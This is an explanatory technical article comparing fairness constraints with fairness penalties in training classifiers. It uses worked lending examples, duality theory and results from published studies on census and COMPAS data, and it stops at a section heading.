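# Fairness constraints versus fairness penalties in training classifiers: tuning cost and accuracy loss

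## Two ways to build fairness into training

Fairness constraints and fairness penalties are two ways to train a classifier so that its decisions differ less between groups of people. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and lenders, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. Classifiers learn from past records, and differences between groups in those records tend to reappear in the predictions, sometimes enlarged. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) describes a set of US census records in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. When Calders and Verwer trained a simple classifier on these records, the gap in predicted high incomes rose to about 34 points. Leaving sex out of the data reduced the gap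 only to 28 points, because other features still carried much of the same information.

Deleting the column that records a protected attribute is not enough to make a classifier fair. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) sorts the alternatives by when they act: on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the decisions afterwards. Penalties and constraints both act on the training. A soft penalty adds an unfairness term, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the quantity that training minimizes. A hard constraint sets a limit on unfairness that the trained model must meet, even if accuracy falls. Advocates of constraints argue that they need less tuning and lose less accuracy. Tuned penalties have done as well in some comparisons, though, and the results depend a good deal on which drawbacks the experimenters counted and the level of fairness at which they compared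 the methods.

### Scores, thresholds and groups

A binary classifier answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It usually uses a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the applicant's features (income, debts, years in the job) into a score between 0 and 1. It then predicts repayment if the score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 suits a lender for whom a default is as bad as turning away a customer who would have repaid. A lender who loses more on a default would set it higher.

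Training adjusts the parameters to make a loss small, where the loss measures how badly the scores fit the known outcomes in the training data. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, uses the log loss, which is −ln(p) for each record, where p is the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the applicant repaid and 2.30 if the applicant defaulted. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of predictions that are right.

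Fairness measures compare groups. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, notes that US law recognises protected categories including race, sex, religion and disability; a protected group is a set of people who share such a characteristic. Suppose that a lender scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
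|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved among them | 72 | 42 |
| Applicants who would default | 20 | 40 |
| Approved among them | 8 | 6 |
| All approvals | 80 | 48 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive prediction, here 0.80 for group A and 0.48 for group B. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 0.32. The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.60. *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the widely used software library Fairlearn, defines both measures this way, using the highest and lowest rates when there are more than two groups. US employment regulation uses a ratio of 0.8 as its "four-fifths" threshold.

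Unlike those two numbers, equalized odds accounts for who would have repaid. It requires groups to have equal true positive rates (the share approved among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (the share approved among those who would default). In the table, the true positive rates are 0.90 and 0.70, a gap of 0.20, and the false positive rates are 0.40 and 0.15, a gap of 0.25. Fairlearn reports the larger gap, 0.25.

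The choice of fairness measure affects how much accuracy is lost, whatever the training method. A lender with perfect foresight would approve 80 applicants from group A and 60 from group B. Because this lender makes no mistakes, it satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it has a demographic parity gap of 0.20. To close the gap, it would have to misjudge at least 20 of the 200 applicants, so no classifier with equal selection rates can exceed an accuracy of 0.90 on these applicants. Part of any accuracy loss can therefore come from the fairness measure itself, and choosing between a penalty and a constraint will not remove that part.

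### The two training problems

Let θ stand for the parameters, L(θ) for the loss, and U(θ) for the unfairness of the resulting classifier, for instance its demographic parity gap on the training data. Training with a soft penalty means solving

minimise L(θ) + λ · U(θ)

and training with a hard constraint means solving

minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ ε.

In the penalised problem, the user chooses λ, the penalty weight. At λ = 2, training trades up to two extra units of loss for each unit of unfairness removed, and at λ = 0 fairness has no effect on training. The resulting fairness gap depends on both λ and the data. In the constrained problem, the user chooses ε, the tolerance for that gap, and the training algorithm has to determine how much extra loss is needed to meet it.

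People who know nothing about training can understand a constraint's tolerance. If 1,000 people apply from each group, a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05 means that the numbers of approvals may differ by at most 50. A regulator can check that limit against a list of decisions. A penalty weight does not show how fair the result is, and its size depends on how the loss is calculated. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) illustrated its method on 5,000 artificial records with weights of 300 and 600, using a loss summed over the records. With an averaged loss, the equivalent weights would have been 0.06 and 0.12. Kamishima and colleagues used weights from 5 to 30 on the census records and up to 300 on artificial data.

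Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that, in deep learning generally, a penalty coefficient "has no meaning on its own", while a constraint level has the same units as the quantity it limits. They also warn that penalties can weaken accountability, because a team whose classifier was supposed to have no fairness gap can lower the coefficient to gain some accuracy, call the change tuning, and never report the resulting gap. The warning is fair, but a team that uses penalties can still publish a target and the gap it measured. The penalised problem doesn't include that target, so somebody has to search for a coefficient that reaches it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may describe the problem better when no one can name a sensible threshold.

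The argument from units also assumes that U is easy to interpret, which it often isn't. The penalty of Kamishima and colleagues uses mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about group membership. For the approvals in the loan table, it is about 0.057. A regulator would find a tolerance on that number no easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

Both problems are also hard to solve with gradient methods, the standard way to train. These methods improve the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the objective. A count of approvals gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the parameters most likely moves no applicant across the threshold and leaves the gap unchanged. When one applicant does cross, that group's selection rate jumps by a hundredth. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, give this flatness as one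 reason for not training on the disparate impact ratio directly. Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no prediction with a smooth function, called a surrogate, such as the score itself.

A surrogate can differ from the measure it replaces. For example, four applicants from group A might all score 0.55, while four from group B score 0.95, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.40. Both groups average 0.55, so a surrogate that compares averages shows no unfairness. But at a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all four applicants from group A and only one from group B. A model can therefore meet a hard constraint on the surrogate exactly and still violate the limit the lender intended. It can also meet the limit on the training data but exceed it on new applicants, which can happen with penalties too.

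### Accuracy loss and tuning cost

Accuracy loss is the accuracy of a model trained with no fairness term minus the accuracy of the fairer model. Both must be the same kind of model, and both accuracies must be measured on data not used in training. Accuracy loss is not very informative unless the fairer model's remaining unfairness is also reported. If a penalised model has an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.15, and a constrained model has an accuracy of 0.76 and a gap of 0.03, the two-point difference in accuracy doesn't show which method is better, since the constrained model may be less accurate only because it is fairer. A proper comparison requires either measuring both methods' accuracies at the same gap or plotting each method's trade-off curve, which shows the best accuracy attainable at each level of unfairness.

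Accuracy loss should also be judged against the accuracy of a trivial classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction. In the loan example, approving all 200 applicants is correct for 140 of them, an accuracy of 0.70, with no gap in selection rates or error rates. The classifier in the table is correct for 160, an accuracy of 0.80. Its advantage in accuracy is therefore ten percentage points, and a fairness method that lowers accuracy by eight points removes most of that advantage.

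A lender can also reach a result between these two without any fairness training, by ignoring the predictions for a random half of the applicants and approving everyone in that half. On average, the selection rates become 0.90 and 0.74, the gap halves to 0.16, and accuracy falls to 0.75. The disparate impact ratio rises to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold. A method with an accuracy of 0.75 and a gap of 0.16 therefore does no better than this random procedure.

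Fairea, a benchmarking tool, applies this idea. As *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) explains, it builds a baseline by replacing growing shares of a model's predictions with the majority class. In the grading that *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes, a method that gives up accuracy for fairness counts as good only if it beats this baseline. Such checks have been rare. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that 254 of 308 experiments compared the fairer model with the original one, while only four publications used a constant classifier as a benchmark.

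Tuning cost is the number of training runs needed to reach an acceptable model, multiplied by the computation each run takes. The number of runs grows quickly when settings interact. For each penalty weight, Bechavod and Ligett used cross-validation to choose the strength of an ordinary regulariser, a term that discourages extreme parameters. On their criminal-justice data, this took five training runs per candidate strength. Searching 20 penalty weights and ten regulariser strengths this way would take 1,000 runs, plus one final run for each penalty weight. A search of that size is practical for logistic regression on a few thousand records, but not for a large neural network.

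Ramirez and colleagues therefore want methods compared by the total computation needed per solution, since a constrained run may be slower than a penalised one but still use less overall if it replaces many. Many constrained algorithms use Lagrange multipliers, weights that the algorithm raises while the model exceeds the limit. The user must choose how fast these weights change, and any runs spent on that choice belong in the total. The case that constraints save computation is strongest for a user with one fixed target. Someone who wants to see the whole trade-off curve before choosing a point needs one run per tolerance, much as a user of penalties needs one run per weight.

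### The early methods

Kamishima and colleagues called their penalty the prejudice remover. They multiplied it by a weight η and added it to the log loss of logistic regression (the λ in their formula belongs to an ordinary regulariser). On 16,281 of the census income records, with sex as the protected characteristic, they obtained the accuracies and gaps below. The last column gives the accuracy that blind replacement would reach at the same gap, which follows from the class shares. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women are in the high-income class, and women make up a third of the records, so predicting a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time.

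| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Blind replacement at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.77 |

At moderate weights, the penalty was about a point more accurate than blind replacement. At a weight of 30, that advantage had almost disappeared. The gap was nearly closed, but the classifier had lost most of its value. The rival method of Calders and Verwer, which adjusts a naive Bayes classifier until the gap is near zero, reached a gap of −0.002 at an accuracy of 0.813. Kamishima and colleagues acknowledged that their method removed prejudice less efficiently. These results are not enough to fault penalties in general, because Kamishima and colleagues reported only three weights in detail. Their objective is also not convex, which means it can have several low points,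 and training occasionally stopped in a poor one.

Zafar and colleagues used a constraint instead, in work first circulated in 2015. They limited the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the score equals the threshold. The covariance is large if members of group A lie mostly on the approval side and members of group B on the other. Using the covariance as a proxy for unfairness keeps the training problem convex for logistic regression and similar models, so a solver can find the best solution for any given limit.

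Zafar and colleagues ran their experiments on 45,222 census records and 41,188 records from a bank's marketing campaign, averaging the results over five random splits. Measured against the disparate impact ratio, their constraint and the penalty of Kamishima and colleagues performed about equally. The constraint was slightly better on the census data and slightly worse on the bank data. The comparison was not quite even, because the penalised model used the protected characteristic when making predictions and the constrained models did not. Still, this early comparison gives little support to the idea that constraints are inherently more accurate, and it does not show that they are easier to tune. The limit applied to a covariance, and Zafar and colleagues could relate it to the disparate impact ratio only by observation, so a user who needed a ratio of 0.8 had to train at several limits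 and check the resulting ratios. They also noted that their constrained problem has an equivalent penalised form, with the Lagrange multipliers as the weights.

Bechavod and Ligett returned to penalties in 2017, this time to reduce gaps in error rates. As a surrogate for those gaps, their penalty compares the two groups' average distances from the decision boundary, separately for people with negative and positive true outcomes. They tested it on COMPAS, which contains records of 5,278 people from Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict reoffending within two years, and the groups are black and white people. Plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.672, with gaps of 0.20 in false positive rates and 0.30 in false negative rates. One version of the penalty cut these gaps to 0.02 and 0.03, with an accuracy of 0.661. A constraint-based method for error rates, from a companion paper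 by Zafar and colleagues, had the same accuracy but gaps of 0.03 and 0.11. The penalty did better even though the constraint's settings were chosen after seeing the test results, which should have favored the constraint.

On census income data, the same penalties look less impressive. Accuracy fell from 0.800 to between 0.776 and 0.783 as the error-rate gaps shrank, and a classifier that always predicts the more common income class gets roughly three quarters of such records right.

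The prejudice remover is still in use. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a version for logistic regression with adjustable strength, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025). *MIFair* (2026) extends the idea to other notions of fairness and estimates the penalty from small batches of data during training, but the user still has to set the penalty's weight.

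## When a penalty and a constraint give the same classifier

Zafar and colleagues could rewrite their constraint as a penalty because their training problem is convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. The log loss of logistic regression is convex in the parameters. So is the size of the covariance that the constraint limits, because for a linear model the covariance is a weighted sum of the parameters. In a convex problem, a penalty can produce every classifier that a constraint can, and the two methods differ only in what the user specifies.

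### The convex result

Suppose that L and U are both convex, and that θ* has the lowest loss of all classifiers with U(θ) ≤ ε. Under mild conditions there is a number λ* ≥ 0, the optimal Lagrange multiplier, for which θ* also minimises the penalised loss L(θ) + λ*·U(θ). Ramirez and colleagues prove this for differentiable functions in two steps. First, they show that the gradient of the penalised loss is zero at θ*. Second, because the penalised loss is convex, any point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. Only the second step depends on convexity.

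Conversely, every penalised solution is also the constrained solution for some tolerance, even without convexity. Suppose that a classifier minimises L + λU for some weight λ and has a gap of 0.07. Any classifier with a lower loss and a gap of 0.07 or less would also have a lower penalised loss, so none can exist. With convexity, the user can reach every tolerance this way, not just some.

The multiplier λ* is the rate at which the lowest attainable loss rises as the tolerance is tightened. As an invented example, let the lowest loss attainable at a gap of u be 0.40 + 2(0.20 − u)². With no fairness term, training gives a gap of 0.20 and a loss of 0.40. A tolerance of 0.10 raises the loss to 0.42, where the curve has a slope of −0.4, so λ* is 0.4. Tightening the tolerance by another 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. At a tolerance of 0.05, λ* is 0.6. At a tolerance of 0.25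 it is zero, because the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit. Training with a fixed penalty weight of 0.4 also gives a gap of 0.10, because reducing the gap further would raise the loss by more than it lowered the penalty. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) uses the multipliers in the same way, to measure how difficult a requirement is to meet.

Even in a convex problem, the user doesn't know in advance which penalty weight matches the constraint and has to search for it. If training finds the minimum of the penalized objective each time, raising the weight never increases U, so the user can tell from each result whether to raise or lower the weight next.

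### Threshold rules

The demographic parity gap is not convex in a model's parameters, because it is calculated by counting approvals. But the problem becomes convex again if the lender optimises the decision rule directly. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) analysed a bank that knows how credit scores are distributed in two groups and how likely repayment is at each score. The bank chooses a probability of lending for each group and score, so its expected profit and selection rates are weighted sums of these probabilities. The best rules are thresholds, where the bank lends to everyone above a certain score, to nobody below it, and to a random share of the applicants exactly at it.

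Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty of λ times a convex function of the gap in selection rates from the bank's profit. They proved that the gap never grows as λ rises and that it approaches zero as λ goes to infinity. The penalised rule therefore moves from the one that maximises profit towards the one that equalises selection rates. If the penalty is λ times the absolute gap, the penalised rule is the same as the constrained rule once λ exceeds some finite value.

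Under their conditions for the best thresholds, λ determines how far the bank moves each group's threshold. Suppose that the group with the lower selection rate makes up 20% of applicants, profit is in dollars per applicant, and λ is 10. The bank lowers this group's threshold until the last borrower it accepts costs it $50 in expectation, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. It raises the other group's threshold until the last applicant it turns away would have earned it $12.50, because 0.8 × 12.50 = 10. The bank stops before reaching these thresholds if the selection rates become equal.

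Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, studied the same trade-off for classifiers that use any number of features. They relate fairness measures to weighted sums of error rates. For example, a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 means that the lower selection rate minus 0.8 times the higher one is at least zero. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, restate Menon and Williamson's equivalence for limits on the difference or ratio between two groups' selection rates or true positive rates. In each of these four cases, the constrained problem is equivalent to a penalised one "for a suitable λ", but the lemma does not provide that value. For a ratio, the penalty must also include the tolerance, as with the 0.8 above, so the user has to set both λ and the tolerance.

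Song and colleagues also give a formula for the best penalised classifier. For a lender who may use group membership, with two groups of equal size and a weight λ on the difference between their selection rates, it gives a threshold of 0.5 + λ for the group with the higher rate and 0.5 − λ for the other. At λ = 0.1, the lender approves members of the first group if their probability of repaying exceeds 0.6, and members of the second if it exceeds 0.4. If the lender cannot see group membership, the threshold varies from applicant to applicant, depending on how strongly their other features suggest membership.

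These equivalences concern ideal rules. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows the whole population, and Song and colleagues let the classifier be any function of the features. A real lender has only a sample and trains a particular kind of model on it.

### How the equivalence fails

A hypothetical lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants. Classifier A has an error rate of 0.15, and its approval rate is 0.20 higher for men than for women. The men it approves include two blocks of applicants. The files within each block look identical, so the lender must approve or reject the whole block. The first block makes up 5% of all applicants, and 75% of its members would repay. The second makes up 10%, and 70% would repay.

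Classifier B is the same as A but rejects the first block. This raises the error rate by 0.05 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.025 and lowers the men's selection rate by 0.10. Classifier C rejects the second block instead, which raises the error rate by 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.04 and lowers the men's selection rate by 0.20.

| Classifier | Error | Gap | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.150 + 0.20λ |
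| B | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.175 + 0.10λ |
| C | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 |

B beats A only if λ exceeds 0.25 and beats C only if λ is below 0.15, so no weight selects B. The penalised problem gives A when λ is below 0.20 and C when λ is above 0.20. The constraint "gap at most 0.10", however, selects B. A lender who needs a gap of at most 0.10 and uses a penalty therefore has to use C, which is 1.5 percentage points less accurate than B.

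On a graph of error against gap, a straight line from A to C passes through an error of 0.17 at a gap of 0.10. B, at 0.175, lies just above that line. Minimising a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line up from below until it first touches one of the points, where the weight sets the line's slope. Whatever its slope, the sliding line touches A or C before it reaches B.

Ramirez and colleagues give a smoother example, adapted from blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova. They minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε. The cosine stands for the loss and the sine for the unfairness. Since the cosine falls as x grows, the best permitted value is the largest one, x = arcsin(ε), and the optimal multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²). For a limit of 0.5, this gives x ≈ 0.52, a loss of 0.87 and a multiplier of 0.58.

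The penalised version is to minimise cos(x) + c·sin(x), where c is the penalty weight. This function is concave, the opposite of convex, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. There are three regimes:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2. The loss is 0, but the sine is 1, so the solution ignores the limit completely.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0. The sine is 0, stricter than the limit requires, and the loss is 1.
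- If c is exactly 1, both ends are minima and nothing between them is.

Even the optimal multiplier fails as a penalty weight. With a limit of 0.5, setting c to 0.58 leads to x = π/2, the worst possible violation. The penalised function is flat at x ≈ 0.52, as the first step of the convex proof requires, but that point is now a local maximum. An algorithm that adjusts its own multiplier can still have trouble here. The simplest version oscillates around the solution, and Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version to reach it.

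### Randomised classifiers

However, the lender can do better than B at a gap of 0.10 by tossing a fair coin for each applicant and applying A or C depending on the result. The expected gap is (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.10, the same as B's, and the expected error is (0.15 + 0.19)/2 = 0.17, which is lower than B's. In practice the lender would be approving half of the second block at random, since A and C treat everybody else alike.

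Randomising in this way restores the equivalence. A mixture's error and selection rates are weighted averages of those of its parts, so mixing fills in the line between A and C. The trade-off curve for mixtures therefore can't bulge upwards between two classifiers, and a straight line can touch it from below at every gap. At λ = 0.20, A, C and every mixture of them have a penalised error of 0.19, while B has 0.195. The constrained solution, now the fair-coin mixture of A and C, is again one of the solutions that minimise the penalised error.

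The cosine example shows the same effect, but larger. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 with equal probability gives an average loss (the sine) of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, while the best single value of x has a loss of 0.87.

The restored equivalence is less convenient than the convex one. Training at λ = 0.20 can return A, C or any mixture of the two, because they all tie. The weight doesn't determine how often to use each classifier, so the lender must work that out from the two classifiers and the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, C should decide three quarters of the cases. The lender must also randomize separately for each applicant. If the lender instead tossed a fair coin once at the start, there would be a 50% chance of using A for everyone, with a gap of 0.20.

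The mixture is also open to an objection of principle, because a coin flip can decide which of two men in the second block with identical files gets a loan. If a lender has to treat identical files alike, it can't use the mixture, and B is the best classifier at that tolerance. The argument of Ramirez and colleagues then stands, since a constraint can select B but a weighted gap can't. If the lender may randomise, their two problems become equivalent again, and what remains of their argument is that the weight takes work to find.

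The theoretical literature often assumes that randomised predictions are acceptable. Menon and Williamson's 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, defines a classifier as a function that gives each case a probability of a positive prediction. The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) returns the randomised classifier with the lowest training error that satisfies the constraints.

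How much randomness a lender needs depends on the data. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) proves that in a broad class of problems the best fair rule has a threshold for each group and may randomise only at the thresholds. The second block falls exactly on a threshold, because its members have a 0.70 probability of repaying and the threshold for men at λ = 0.20 is 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70. If probabilities of repayment vary continuously, hardly anyone falls exactly on a threshold and randomising becomes unnecessary. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) makes this assumption so that it can consider only deterministic classifiers. Song and colleagues state their lemma for deterministic classifiers and any distribution of the data, but it needs a similar condition, because such an equivalence can fail when applicants come in indivisible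 blocks.

### Small duality gaps for rich models

Luiz Chamon, Alejandro Ribeiro and co-authors have worked out how far the two problems can differ when the model is flexible. They measure the difference by the duality gap. For any weight λ, the minimum of L + λ(U − ε) is a lower bound on the loss of the constrained solution, because that solution has U − ε at or below zero and the penalty term adds nothing to its loss. The duality gap is the constrained loss minus the highest of these bounds. For the lender, the highest bound is 0.17, at λ = 0.20, and the constrained error is 0.175, so the gap is 0.005. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the gap is about 0.37. Both gaps equal the improvement that randomising would bring.

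*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* starts with an ideal problem, in which the model is not restricted to a particular formula. There the duality gap is zero even if the losses are not convex. The reason is easiest to see with the second block. If its members differed in some trivial detail, such as the last digit of their income, a flexible model could approve those with even digits and reject those with odd ones. It would reach an error of 0.17 and a gap of 0.10 with no coin at all. (Whether an applicant would prefer to lose a loan to an odd digit than to a coin is another matter.)

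Real models can only approximate the ideal one. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) bounds the resulting error. With high probability, the best bound computed from the training data differs from the ideal constrained loss by at most

(1 + ‖λ*‖₁) · M · ν + V

where ν measures how closely the model class can imitate an arbitrary function, M limits how sharply the losses respond to a change in the model's output, and ‖λ*‖₁ is the sum of the optimal multipliers. V is a sampling error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training records. If M is 1, ν is 0.01 and the only multiplier is 0.2, the first term is 0.012. If the limit is so demanding that the multiplier is 5, the term grows to 0.06. A price that is high to begin with therefore also makes the guarantee weaker. A richer model reduces ν, but it increases V, since a more complex class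 needs more data.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) adapts a later version to a fairness problem and sets out three: the outcome takes a finite number of values, such as "repays" and "defaults"; at least one classifier satisfies the limits; and, among people with the same outcome, no single combination of features accounts for a positive share of the population. Data with only a few coarse categories, such as the two blocks, violate the last condition. In *Everywhere Learning* (2026), the penalised and constrained optima have equal values for convex model classes and losses if suitable multipliers exist. For richer classes, the paper replaces convexity of the class with a universality condition, roughly that the class can approximate any relevant function, and an approximation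 term remains in the result.

A penalty and a constraint are therefore most likely to give the same classifier when the model is simple, with a convex loss and convex surrogates, or very flexible and trained on plenty of data. They are least likely to do so when the model sorts people into a few blocks, as a short scorecard or a shallow decision tree does.

A small duality gap concerns the loss and doesn't ensure that the trained model meets the limit. At λ = 0.20, for example, training may return A. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that algorithms that update the multipliers during training converge to the right loss even without convexity, but the final model may violate the constraints. To guarantee that the constraints are met, the user would have to randomise over all the models that training passed through, which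 they consider impractical in virtually any modern application. They show that rich models reduce the violation, and suggest that this explains why such algorithms have worked well. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* reports that researchers usually keep the final model or the best one that meets the limits, and often find that it performs well.

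### Three kinds of penalty

How closely a penalty matches a constraint also depends on the unfairness term, and papers call at least three different terms a "penalty". The first is a weighted rate, such as λ times the signed gap (the men's selection rate minus the women's). The second is the absolute or squared gap, which is smallest when the gap is zero. The third counts only the part of the gap above the tolerance, such as λ times any excess over 0.10.

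Adding a classifier D, which rejects both blocks, to the lender's example shows how the penalties differ. D has an error rate of 0.215 and puts women ahead by 0.10. The table lists the weights at which each penalty gives each classifier.

| Penalty on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap (weighted rate) | below 0.20 | never | 0.20 to 0.25 | above 0.25 |
| Absolute gap | below 0.20 | never | above 0.20 | never |
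| Squared gap | below 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.5 | above 1.5 | never |
| Excess over 0.10 | below 0.25 | above 0.25 | never | never |

A weighted rate has no target, so once the weight is high enough, training continues past equality and starts to favour the other group, as it does with D. Song and colleagues use a penalty of this kind. In their formula for two equal groups, a weight of 0.5 puts the thresholds at 1 and 0, so the lender rejects everybody in one group and approves everybody in the other.

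A penalty on the absolute gap can't overshoot, but it can still skip B. A penalty on the squared gap finds B here, at weights between 0.83 and 1.5, because squaring penalises large gaps disproportionately. Squaring changes the penalised problem but not the constrained one, since a limit of 0.10 on the gap is the same as a limit of 0.01 on its square. It doesn't always help. In the cosine example, minimising cos(x) + c·sin²(x) still leads to one end of the range or the other, with the switch again at c = 1.

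Ramirez and colleagues criticize fixed weighted sums of the loss and the constrained quantity. Their critique applies fully to the weighted rate, but it applies to the absolute gap only when the tolerance is above zero. When the tolerance is zero, any gap is a violation, so penalizing the absolute gap is the same as penalizing the excess over the tolerance, and by Liu and colleagues' result a large enough finite weight gives the constrained rule. The squared gap is an intermediate case, since it works on some trade-off curves where a plain weighted gap fails. Penalties with a target of zero do not always jump from one extreme to the other on real data. On the census records, for example, the prejudice remover of Kamishima and colleagues closed the gap in stages as its weight rose.

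The critique does not apply to penalties on only the excess over a tolerance, which Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt. The user must set the tolerance, as with a constraint, and the weight only has to be large enough. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the constrained solution minimizes the penalized objective for any weight above 1.73.

Many users would square the excess to make it smooth, but a fixed weight then leaves a small violation. With the invented loss curve from the convex case and a tolerance of 0.10, a weight of 20 on the squared excess gives a gap of 0.109, and a weight of 200 gives 0.101. Classical penalty methods therefore raise the weight in stages. Gradient training may also not find the lowest point of the penalized loss, even when that point is the right solution. In the cosine example with a weight of 2 on the plain excess, a run that starts at any x above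 about 1.11 moves away from the solution and ends at π/2, where the violation is greatest.

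## Counting training runs: the Mila experiments

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, the user has to find it, and each attempt takes a full training run. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, see this search as one of the main reasons to prefer constraints. In the latest version of their position paper, from October 2026, Ramirez and colleagues compare fixed penalties with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training and can therefore reach a stated limit in a single run. They support the argument with two small experiments. One requires a linear classifier to give one class a minimum average probability, and the other limits a neural network to half of its connections.

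### Adjusting the multiplier during training

The Lagrangian of a constrained problem is L(θ) + λ(U(θ) − ε). With λ held fixed, it differs from the penalised loss only by a constant. Gradient descent-ascent, the simplest Lagrangian method, changes λ as it goes. At each step it moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the Lagrangian, and it updates the multiplier by the rule

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (U(θ) − ε))

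where η is the multiplier's step size. The multiplier rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance, in proportion to the excess, and falls once the gap is below it.

The invented loss curve from the convex case illustrates the method. On that curve, the lowest loss at a gap of u is 0.40 + 2(0.20 − u)², and the optimal multiplier for a tolerance of 0.10 is 0.4. For simplicity, the gap is the model's only parameter, and each step changes it by 0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian. With η = 2, the first update raises the multiplier from 0 to 2 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.20. The table shows eight updates, alongside a damped version of the method.

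| Update | Gap, plain | Multiplier, plain | Gap, damped | Multiplier, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.40 | 0.132 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.56 | 0.114 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.66 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.68 | 0.100 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.65 | 0.098 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.57 | 0.097 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.054 | 0.47 | 0.098 | 0.41 |

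The plain method meets the tolerance at the fifth update but then overshoots to a gap of 0.052, because the multiplier has by then accumulated several steps of violations and takes several more to come down. Here the swings die out, and the gap and multiplier settle at 0.10 and 0.4. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, saw the same overshoot when they trained neural networks under a size limit. They fixed it by resetting the multiplier to zero whenever the model met the limit, so that training again minimizes only the loss, though this can leave the model slightly over the limit.

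If the problem is not convex, the swings may never die out. In the cosine example, descent always moves the model away from the constrained solution, and the multiplier corrects this too late.

The augmented Lagrangian method damps these swings by adding a quadratic term, (c/2)(U(θ) − ε)², when the gap is near or above the tolerance. The total weight on unfairness then becomes λ + c(U(θ) − ε). Because λ reflects past violations and the added term reflects the current one, the weight rises sooner and eases as soon as the gap falls below the tolerance. The damped columns in the table use c = 4, and the gap never falls below 0.097. The quadratic term also adds curvature. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, a c above about 1.54 turns the constrained solution into a local minimum. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent technique from control engineering there, the PI (proportional-integral)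 controller. It recovered the right answer at all eight limits they tried, but it required them to choose one more number.

### True rates for the multiplier, surrogates for the model

When both updates use a surrogate, descent-ascent limits the surrogate rather than the approvals. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that only the model's update needs a slope. The multiplier's update needs only the size of the gap, which the algorithm can find by counting approvals.

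Their proxy-Lagrangian method therefore uses a surrogate to update the model and the true rate to update the multiplier. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the true gap is 0.04 and the surrogate gap is 0.09. An algorithm that used the surrogate throughout would keep raising the multiplier, giving up accuracy to meet a limit the model already meets. The proxy method would lower the multiplier.

The method's guarantee applies to a random mixture of models saved during training, and it assumes a procedure that can nearly minimise the model's objective at every round. Cotter and colleagues prove that a problem with m limits needs a mixture of at most m + 1 models. With one limit, that means at most two models, as in the lender's mixture of A and C. They also tested a simpler variant that keeps the single saved model that ranks best on both error and violation. This variant has no guarantee, but they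 found it often worked just as well.

### The probability experiment

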